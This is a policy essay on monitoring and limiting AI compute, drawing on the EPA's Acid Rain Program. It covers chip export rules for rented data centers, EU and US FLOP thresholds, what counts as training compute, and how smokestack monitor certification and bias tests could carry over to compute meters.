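A register built from sales records goes out of date when a buyer resells the chips. Smugglers exploit this by sending chips through a country where the sale is legal. The US Commerce Department considers the risk of such diversion higher than normal in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

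Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier of computing power, is under scrutiny. According to reports cited by CyberScoop, it made deals with Nvidia worth about $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of the company's internal records, which show about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and related transactions in 2024 and 2025. A Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

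Renting is a different problem, because the chips may never move. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, refers to a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. An inspector with a perfect register of the chips could have found every one in its place, so the register would also have to name the company using them.

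EPA never needed to know who bought the electricity, because the sulfur left the same stack regardless and the plant's owner could be held responsible for all of it. A compute limit on a company or a country applies to the user, who may own no chips. A limit on single training runs has the same difficulty, since a developer could rent chips from several operators, each of which would see only part of the run.

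Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This advice is easy to follow but covers only companies the United States has already identified.

### What the November 2026 rule requires data centers to know

Until recently, American export controls applied mainly to shipping chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license to receive advanced chips, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced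 Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May, but it could rent the same chips from somebody else.

BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant compute" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In US export law, "know" also covers ignoring obvious warning signs.

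The rule defines significant compute by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 each. The total includes "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and workloads over a network as though they were one site.

The rule calls for operators to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A company registered in Singapore, for example, may have a parent in Shanghai. The operator also has to know how much computing power all such customers can use together, at every linked site, and to keep checking, because the rule covers changes of use long after the original sale. An operator that was already serving these customers above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a license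 or may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals contestable.

The same rule requires licenses for chips going to the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so BIS will collect some of the sales records that a register would need.

Banks also increasingly want borrowers to prove they have export licenses before they can draw on loans to buy advanced chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Southeast Asia's boom in data center lending amounts to $48 billion. A bank that refuses to release the money can stop a purchase before a regulator hears of it.

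The rule is the closest thing yet to a list of who uses large amounts of rented compute, but its purpose is to keep Chinese companies away from American chips. Operators do not have to ask American or European customers the same questions. The threshold also depends on how much hardware a customer can use, regardless of what the customer does with it.

### Whether small clusters can be left out

The EPA could leave small units unmetered because their combined emissions were small. But many small clusters can train a single model together, and that model could be as dangerous as one trained in a large data center.

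Distance has so far made it difficult to split a training run across sites. During training, each chip processes part of the data and then shares its proposed changes to the model with the others. Fast cables inside one building make this exchange quick, but over ordinary long-distance links the chips would spend much of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site work longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to let many data centers work together as one, and they expect that several sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run.

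They also think a limit would change where training happens. Without one, developers prefer a few giant sites, but a treaty banning large runs would give violators a reason to spread the work over sites too small to attract attention. Data from before the ban could therefore make small sites look harmless.

EPA's 1 percent test would exempt too much compute. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If they were as fast as H100s and worked together well, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months at full speed, or six months at a third of that speed. Spreading them across the world would slow them further, but the exempted amount would still not be negligible.

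Recent proposals set widely different size thresholds for monitoring. The table converts each threshold to H100s and shows how much one site of that size could compute in a year at full speed. The last column divides the size of the proposal's prohibited training run by that amount.

| Rule or proposal | Monitoring, licensing or control starts at | FLOP per site in a year | Sites needed to reach the prohibited run in a year |
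|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 H100s | 3 × 10^24 | about 320 |
| US remote-access rule | about 760 H100s | 2 × 10^25 | no prohibited run |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 | about 32 |

Even a low cutoff can be unsafe, because its safety depends on the ceiling it protects and on how well separate sites can cooperate. Two sites just under Scher and colleagues' cutoff could in theory break their treaty's ban within a year, because the ban is so strict. Someone would need hundreds of sites to break the limit in Miotti and colleagues' plan that quickly, since it allows runs a thousand times larger. In practice both numbers would be higher, because no cluster runs at full speed all year.

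Most of these clusters are still too small to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, but that deliberate hiding could defeat a search even above that size. They expect the necessary cutoff to keep falling as algorithms improve and training needs less communication between sites. A regulator that started metering at 10,000 H100s because satellites can detect sites of that size would be choosing the number for convenience.

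EPA's default rates don't transfer easily either. The equivalent for a small data center would be to assume, instead of metering, that every chip spent the whole year on one training run. A university with 500 H100s would then report about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times the run that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, even if it had trained nothing. An overestimate cost a small power plant a few extra allowances, but under a ban it would make an innocent laboratory look like a violator. The default would work better under a tradable cap, where the university could buy a few more permits or install a meter.

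The 1993 fuel condition is a more useful model because it limited what an exempt unit could do. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit for chips. A group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send a chatbot's answers but too slow for the exchanges that training requires. A regulator could exempt small clusters built this way, since joining them would gain little for training. Inspectors would need to check that nobody added a faster cable.

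Exempting small clusters would not work for a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Many experiments fit on a few chips, so a company could move them to exempt clusters and keep its large data centers within the limit. For this kind of limit, the rules should exempt small companies and list every chip that a large company owns or rents.

Regulators could also copy EPA's treatment of low emitters inside the program, by listing every advanced chip but metering only the larger clusters. Registering a chip when it leaves the factory costs little compared with monitoring its use. If distributed training improved and the cutoff had to fall from 1,000 chips to 100, the regulator would already know where the smaller clusters were.

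## What is counted: tons of gas, operations and chip-hours

The Acid Rain Program counted tons of sulfur dioxide, which are easy to count because every molecule of the gas is the same and burning a pound of sulfur in fuel makes about two pounds of it. A plant's owner owed one allowance for each ton, regardless of why the plant had run and whether the owner had switched off a scrubber to save money or the scrubber had broken down.

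Counting tons did not account for where the gas came down. An allowance covered a ton emitted anywhere in the country, but a ton released upwind of New York's lakes did them more harm than a ton released in Florida. This was tolerable while the aim was to cut the national total. It became a legal problem when EPA tried to use a similar market to protect states from their neighbors' pollution. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that a regional market could not guarantee that each upwind state would cut its own contribution, and EPA's replacement rule gave each covered state its own limit. The dispute did much to ruin the allowance market.

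No single unit of compute suits every limit. Proposals set limits in total FLOP, chip-hours or percentages, and the same company could comply with a limit in one unit while exceeding a limit in another.

### FLOP, chip-hours and shares

A FLOP total measures the arithmetic in a job, regardless of which chips did it or how long they took, so it is the natural unit for a limit on one training run. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, an agreement can also set its threshold in FLOP per second or in total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules. Those units measure a cluster's capacity, so an inspector can check them by counting chips.

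A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Cloud companies already track and bill their customers this way, which is why Christoph considers compute as measurable as carbon in a smokestack. But a new chip does much more in an hour than an old one, so chip-hours have to be converted to a common unit. Larsen and Dean would convert them to H100-equivalents and have companies publish their conversion ratios.

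Choosing those ratios takes judgment. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 new chips and serves its customers on 50,000 old ones. The new chips are three times as fast at arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data, which often limits how fast a job runs. Research takes 75 percent of the company's compute if the chips are weighted by arithmetic speed, and 67 percent if they are weighted by the speed of moving data.

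An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Its total processing performance is the same for both, because that measure takes the length of the numbers into account. A limit in chip-hours would let a developer do up to twice as much training within the same allowance by switching to shorter numbers, provided the model still learned well. A limit in FLOP would not allow this extra training, because European guidance counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

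A percentage limit allows more compute as a company grows. Larsen and Dean's ceiling would cut capabilities research at their example company from 64 units of compute in every 100 to 15. If the company's total compute then grew fourfold in a year, the ceiling would rise to 60 units, almost as much as the company used before the limit, though still far below the 256 units it would have used without one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) write that a percentage cap brings an immediate slowdown, while rules on which models a company may use for research bring longer-term benefits. They would ideally combine the two.

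### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

The most detailed official method is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers according to their training compute, so the Commission had to explain how to calculate it. Its hardware method is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is average utilization, the fraction of that peak speed the chips actually reach. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

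The first three terms are easy to establish from purchase records, job logs and the chip maker's specifications. Utilization is harder to establish because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and a long run also loses time to breakdowns.

Suppose a developer uses 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At full speed the chips would do 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP. If the legal threshold is 10^26, the total is above it at 35 percent utilization (1.09 × 10^26) and below it at 30 percent (0.93 × 10^26). The total reaches the threshold at about 32 percent, and an honest engineer's estimate of utilization could easily be off by two or three percentage points in either direction.

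The Commission would accept either figure. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent of the estimate they report, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. For an estimate of 1.09 × 10^26, the margin runs from 0.76 × 10^26 to 1.42 × 10^26. The Commission asks for two significant digits, though the second means little with a margin that wide.

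The margin is generous partly because developers must estimate compute before the main pretraining run starts, when they can only forecast utilization. If they expect to cross the AI Act's higher threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute use during training.

The Commission also allows an estimate based on the model's design. For many large language models, C is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 35 percent case above. With 31 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.93 × 10^26, which matches the 30 percent case. An auditor who knew the model's size and the amount of training data could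 therefore resolve most of the dispute over utilization.

This cross-check works best for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many developers use designs that activate only some parameters, and the simple formula gives too high a figure for those. In the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, researchers discuss how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and argue for standard methods.

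The two methods can also give different counts because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Commission doesn't require developers to count this repeated work. The design formula leaves it out automatically, but a utilization figure taken from the chips includes it unless somebody subtracts it.

### The thresholds in current law

The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

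The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It chose this figure because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model with the most parameters used the least compute.

Neither number is conclusive. A company that spent 10^24 FLOP on a model that only transcribes speech would be outside the rules for general-purpose models, because the model's use is too narrow. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it can't base its case on having installed good safeguards.

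President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and also counts operations from later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but the governor vetoed it.

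The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations quickly became outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The largest runs were near 10^27 operations, so the threshold was about a hundred times too low to pick out the most advanced models, as it was meant to.

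An outdated threshold in a reporting rule mostly creates extra paperwork, but a prohibition set at the wrong level would either block ordinary products or allow the models it was meant to prevent.

### What counts as training

There is no agreed standard for which computation belongs in the total. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later improvements.

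This was a reasonable shortcut when the EU was drafting its law. At the time, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers have since come to rely much more on synthetic data (training text written by AI), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), and reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

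The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Applying it takes many decisions. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is private, even for samples the developer threw away, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count, because the developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

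What counts in reinforcement learning is less clear. The compute that adjusts the model's parameters counts, but the compute used to train a separate "reward model" to score its answers doesn't. The answers probably count as private synthetic data, though the Commission doesn't mention them by name.

Failed experiments don't count if they only taught the researchers something. The compute used to train a large model also doesn't count toward a smaller model distilled from it, although the smaller one would be much worse without it. A developer could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train the large model and leave all of it out of the small one's total.

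These choices can matter as much as utilization. A company might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^25 for private synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 for failed experiments. Its total would be 0.8 × 10^26 if only pretraining counts, 1.05 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules and 1.35 × 10^26 if everything counts. Only the first total is below a threshold of 10^26.

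The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens if the changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company modifying a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train could therefore use almost 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, more than enough to train a model above the AI Act's main threshold from scratch.

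Sulfur dioxide monitoring raised few questions like these. EPA did not have to decide whether a ton from a test burn was part of a plant's real production, because the gas came out of the same stack.

### Research that raises capabilities and research that does not

Larsen and Dean's proposal needs a different definition, because it limits a company's research as a whole. They count compute as "capabilities" if the work it is used for has any positive effect on what the company's AI systems can do, even if that work also makes them safer. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. Evaluations, for example, could count or not, depending on how much they help the company improve its models.

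Their definition is much broader than the Commission's, as this comparison shows.

| Compute used for | European Commission's training total | Larsen and Dean's capabilities share |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, if it makes models more capable |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | No | Yes |
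| A larger model that a smaller one imitates | No | Yes |
| Safety tests | No | No, if they do little for capabilities |
| Answering customers | No | No, unless the traffic feeds back into training |

Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company can't use its supposedly non-capabilities compute to greatly improve its models. But someone still has to judge whether that condition holds, and the hardest cases are useful for both capabilities and other purposes. For instance, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots good enough to sell. An auditor who had labeled the early experiments as safety work would have understood the researchers' intentions but missed that the work would also improve the models.

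Westover and Sheffield set two requirements for a workable definition of capabilities research. Restricting whatever it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They consider it impossible to predict whether each project will improve capabilities, so they would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research through. They also see little need to argue about activities that use very little compute. A small experiment can still lead to an important discovery, but a limit on compute would be a poor way to stop such experiments.

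EPA's default emission rates for small plants also erred on the high side, but an owner who disputed the default could measure the plant's real emissions instead. An AI company could not settle a similar dispute by measurement, because chips don't record what the researchers hoped to learn. Counting too much as capabilities work also hurts safety research. Under a 15 percent ceiling, a safety project with some commercial value would have to compete for compute with the company's next model, and would often lose.

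How much this matters depends on how often the two kinds of research overlap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* presents an economic model in which a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. The overlap is therefore worth measuring before a government commits to a percentage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's compute allocation among its three public measures, but one company's categories aren't enough to decide how every company should separate the two kinds of research.

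Other proposals try to make the line easier to draw. The minimum share for outside customers that the AI Futures Project suggested would require an auditor to separate customers from staff, which is simpler than judging research. The auditor would also have to check that the customers were real and that their traffic was not feeding the next model. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would name the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers or building new applications. A short list is easier to check than a general definition, but regulators would have to know in advance which research was dangerous and update the list as methods changed.

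### How better algorithms change what a FLOP buys

A ton of sulfur dioxide did about as much damage in 2010 as in 1995, so Congress could set a permanent cap. A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. That estimate is a few years old, and the current rate may be different.

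At that rate, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP could, after three years, train a model as good as one that needed 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To keep capabilities level, a regulator would have to halve the ceiling every nine months. A model that took 10^27 FLOP to train would take only 10^26 about two and a half years later. Clusters a tenth of the size could then train it, including many that a register might have exempted.

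Cheaper hardware also contributes to this falling cost, and Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two results in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the developers who already had the most compute can also get better performance from it. A falling ceiling on single runs could restrain the performance effect, but to deal with the access effect a regulator would have to monitor a growing number of small developers.

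The EU gave the Commission power to adjust its thresholds to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The slow progress of the first review suggests this power may not be enough. A law could instead lower the thresholds automatically on a schedule, but nobody knows how fast algorithms and hardware will improve, and a schedule that lowered them too fast would eventually prohibit harmless models.

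FLOP totals are also only a rough guide to a model's abilities. More compute reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from how the tests are scored.

One response is to limit the result of training instead of the compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their AI systems well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent record for Anthropic's models that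 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss would not need to be adjusted every time somebody found a more efficient way to train, because a better algorithm lowers the loss just as more compute does. Companies would have to measure loss on the same text, though, and keep that text out of their training data.

Kaplan's main reservation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore encourage developers to stop pretraining just short of the limit and put the rest of their compute into reinforcement learning, much as local air-quality standards encouraged utilities to build tall stacks.

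## How a smokestack monitor works and is checked

In a smokestack, one monitor measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide and another measures how much gas is flowing past. A computer multiplies the two readings to get pounds of sulfur dioxide per hour. Either reading can be wrong, so EPA requires owners to test the equipment before they rely on it, every day while it runs, every quarter, and once or twice a year against a separate set of instruments. Some of these tests could work on a compute meter with few changes, but the most important one is harder to copy.

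### From the stack to the ton

At many plants, a pump draws gas from the stack through a probe and sends it down a tube to an analyzer in a climate-controlled shelter. Water in the gas would condense on the way, so a common design dilutes the sample with purified air to keep it above its dew point. Other systems analyze the gas in place by shining a beam of light across the stack. The flow monitor always works inside the stack, using pressure differences, heat or ultrasound.

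A flow monitor's position matters because smoke swirls after a bend and moves unevenly near the walls. Under the specifications in J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule, the monitor should normally sit at least eight stack diameters beyond the last disturbance, or 160 feet in a stack 20 feet wide. Owners without that much room can use a shorter distance or show by testing that the location works.

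The monitors must take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and an hourly average normally needs a valid reading from each quarter of the hour. The computer then applies this formula:

E = K × C × Q

E is the sulfur dioxide emitted in pounds per hour, C is its concentration in parts per million, and Q is the flow of smoke in standard cubic feet per hour, the volume the smoke would fill at a fixed temperature and pressure. J. J. Keller's *Appendix F to Part 75* (2023) gives K as 1.660 × 10^-7. A standard cubic foot of pure sulfur dioxide weighs about 0.166 pounds, and K is a millionth of that because it is the weight of sulfur dioxide in a standard cubic foot of smoke at one part per million.

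If a coal unit's smoke contains 500 parts per million of sulfur dioxide and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour, the unit emits 4,980 pounds of the gas an hour, or about 2.5 tons. If it runs at that rate for 8,000 hours in a year, it emits about 19,900 tons and its owner needs that many allowances.

The formula multiplies the two readings, so their errors compound. If both monitors read 5 percent low, the formula gives 4,494 pounds an hour, almost 10 percent too little. Part 75 sets a separate accuracy limit for each monitor, but the paragraph reserved for a combined limit is empty.

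A mismatch in moisture between measurements can cause as much error as a faulty monitor. Some analyzers dry the sample first, which makes the remaining gases more concentrated, while flow monitors measure the wet smoke. If a tenth of the smoke is water vapor and the true concentration in the stack is 450 parts per million, the dried sample will read 500. In that case, the owner has to measure the moisture and correct for it.

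### Certification

An owner cannot simply install a monitor and start reporting its readings. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) sets out five steps:

1. At least 21 days before testing, the owner submits a monitoring plan. It gives the make, model and serial number of each analyzer, the formulas the computer will use, and diagrams of the equipment.
2. The owner gives regulators at least 21 days' notice of the tests.
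3. Testers check the whole system, including whether the software does the calculations correctly.
4. The owner applies for certification within 45 days of finishing the tests.
5. Regulators have 120 days to approve or reject a complete application. If they do neither, a system that passed its tests counts as certified.

Readings normally count from the hour the system passes its tests, so the owner doesn't lose the data collected during the four-month review. Owners had to finish the tests, as well as install the equipment, by the 1993 and 1995 deadlines in eCFR's *Title 40*, the government's online edition of the environmental regulations.

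An owner who replaces an analyzer or moves a probe has to repeat most of the certification process, though smaller changes need only a diagnostic test.

### Daily and quarterly checks

Every day, the system feeds the analyzer two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one much stronger. Each gas enters as close to the probe tip as practical and passes through the same filters and tubes as the smoke, so the test reveals leaks and clogged filters as well as analyzer faults. Owners must record the reading before anyone resets the instrument, so that the record shows how far it had drifted.

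Suppliers can trace the contents of calibration gas cylinders to standards kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory. The usual kind of certified cylinder must be within 2 percent of the concentration on its label, with 95 percent confidence. Readings from a plant in Ohio are therefore closely comparable to readings from a plant in Georgia, which matters when the plants' owners trade allowances.

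Flow monitors get a weaker daily check than gas monitors because a cylinder cannot supply a reference sample of moving smoke. The system sends the flow monitor an electronic signal or a pulse of pressure and compares the response with the expected value. This tests the electronics but not whether the monitor measures the real flow correctly, which is one reason flow became the subject of a long dispute.

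The table shows the main tests for a certified monitor at a large coal unit. Units with low concentrations or slow-moving smoke can meet alternative limits.

| Test | Frequency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration with known gases or signals | Daily | Within 5 percent of span for sulfur dioxide, 6 percent for flow |
| Linearity check with three strengths of gas | Quarterly | Within 5 percent of each gas's true concentration |
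| Comparison of flow with the unit's electrical output | Quarterly | Average within 15 percent of the ratio found in the last full test, or 10 percent if the flow data include a bias adjustment |
| Relative accuracy test | Once or twice a year | Within 10 percent of an independent measurement |

The span is roughly the highest value the monitor should have to read. If the example unit's span were 1,000 parts per million, the daily check would allow an error of 50 parts per million. At a reading of 500, that is 10 percent, enough to hide about 2,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. The daily check is good at finding breakdowns, but the owner needs a stricter test to find a small, steady error.

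The quarterly comparison with electrical output needs no extra equipment. A unit making the same amount of power should produce about the same amount of smoke, so if the ratio of smoke to power drifts, the flow monitor may be faulty.

### The relative accuracy test

For this test, a crew brings its own instruments, often in a van, and samples the same smoke at the same time as the plant's monitor. The crew follows an EPA-approved reference method. For gases, it does at least nine runs of at least 21 minutes each while the unit burns its normal fuel at a normal load. For a new flow monitor, the crew normally repeats the nine runs at low, medium and high load.

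The crew may do extra runs and discard up to three, as long as nine remain. This lets the crew drop some inconvenient results, but it must report the discarded runs too. Since 2012 the testing company has also had to show that it meets a professional standard, and a qualified person must supervise on site.

EPA's *Overview* (2015), from a guide for monitor operators, explains the calculation:

relative accuracy = (|d| + c) / R × 100

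Here d is the average difference between the crew's readings and the monitor's, and R is the crew's average reading. The term c allows for chance and equals t × S / √n, where n is the number of runs, S is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a value from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs). A monitor fails if the result is above 10 percent.

Suppose the crew's nine readings at the example unit average 500 parts per million, the plant's monitor averages 475, and the standard deviation of the differences is 12. Then c is 2.306 × 12 / 3, or about 9.2, and the relative accuracy is (25 + 9.2) / 500, or 6.8 percent. The monitor passes comfortably, although its readings average 5 percent low.

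### The bias test

Before Part 75, federal rules relied on the relative accuracy test alone. EPA recognized that this test was not enough for a market, because a monitor could read 9 percent low year after year and still pass a 10 percent limit. At the example unit, that would save the owner almost 1,800 allowances a year.

The bias test uses the same nine pairs of readings to detect a steady error of this kind. The monitor fails if its readings average lower than the crew's and the difference d is greater than c. In the example, 25 is greater than 9.2, so the error is too large and too consistent to put down to chance. The owner can find and fix the cause, which EPA prefers, or multiply later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

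factor = 1 + |d| / M

M is the monitor's average reading during the test. The factor is 1 + 25 / 475, or 1.053, which corrects a reading of 475 to 500. This factor applies until the next test. According to EPA, owners who leave a bias uncorrected typically have to add 3 to 4 percent to their readings.

Without the adjustment, the unit in the example would report about 18,900 tons instead of 19,900, and its owner would keep roughly 1,000 allowances that it should have surrendered. At $300 each, the 2004 price that Schakenbach and colleagues use, the allowances kept each year would be worth about $300,000.

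If a monitor reads 5 percent high, the owner gets no matching discount and has to surrender about 1,000 extra allowances until someone repairs it. This is lopsided, but owners already have every reason to look for high readings, so the rule only needs to deal with the low readings they might prefer to ignore.

EPA acknowledges that the test is lenient in one respect. It treats a low reading as random error unless chance would produce one that low less than 2.5 percent of the time. An erratic monitor has a large c, so it can read somewhat low without an adjustment. The relative accuracy limit restricts this error, because if d is no greater than c, and the two together are no more than 10 percent of R, then d can't be more than 5 percent of R. In the worst case, an owner could still avoid surrendering about 1,000 allowances.

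Actual monitors do much better than the limit, with relative accuracy results that average 2.5 percent or better, according to Schakenbach and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, a monitor at 2.5 percent could read at most 1.25 percent low without triggering an adjustment, which is about 250 tons at the example unit. The adjustment also applies only to readings after the test, so an owner may keep any savings from a monitor that drifted low in the months before it.

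### Results instead of prescribed equipment

EPA set limits on error and let owners choose which monitor to buy to meet them, because smoke differs in temperature, moisture and composition from plant to plant and no design suits them all. It did specify some practical matters, such as where to sample, how often to take a reading, and that the monitor must have a port for calibration gas.

Owners can also ask to use a different method. They have to test it side by side with a certified monitor or a reference method and show that it is as precise, reliable and prompt. A method that only estimates emissions, for example from the unit's operating data, faces the same kind of bias test, according to the eCFR. EPA has approved few of these requests, partly because the requirements are demanding, but it has allowed many small departures from the rule. When many owners ask for the same departure,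 the agency often changes the rule.

A monitor whose relative accuracy is 7.5 percent or better needs the full test once a year instead of twice, and by 2009 most monitors were on the yearly schedule. The prospect of less testing gives owners a reason to keep their monitors more accurate than the 10 percent limit requires, and it costs the government nothing. But errors have more time to build up between yearly tests. The monitor in the example would qualify for yearly testing even though it reads 5 percent low, although the bias adjustment would remove most of the harm.

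Performance standards work only if someone can check the results independently. The European Commission's 30 percent margin for estimates of training compute is a performance standard, but the Commission has no equivalent of the crews that test smokestack monitors, so developers largely judge their own accuracy.

### Which checks could work on compute

Certification would be the easiest part to copy. A data center could file a plan listing its chips by serial number, the software that counts their work, and the formulas that turn the counts into FLOP or chip-hours. Testers could feed the software made-up records and check its totals. But data centers change far more often than smokestacks. If every new batch of chips or software update meant a 120-day review, a large part of the industry would always be awaiting certification. So a compute rule would have to allow most changes after a quick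 diagnostic test.

A compute meter could be calibrated with a standard workload, a job whose FLOP count anyone can work out in advance. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 100,000 rows each takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so a job that did this a million times should add 2 × 10^21 to the meter. In this respect the workload is a better reference than a cylinder of gas, whose labeled concentration has a 2 percent uncertainty that the FLOP count does not.

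It would be especially useful for checking utilization. In the earlier example of a developer with 40,000 chips, the run crossed the legal threshold at about 32 percent utilization. If tests had shown that a counter was accurate to within 5 percent, a reading of 35 percent would mean that true utilization was at least 33 percent, and the developer could no longer argue that the run was below the threshold.

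Testers would need more than one workload. Multiplying large tables keeps a chip busy almost all the time, but a real training run does not, and a counter might be accurate for one and wrong for the other. Testers could use several workloads that keep the chips busy to different degrees, much as the quarterly linearity check uses three strengths of gas. They would also want some that repeat calculations to save memory, to check that the meter excludes the repeated work when the rules require it.

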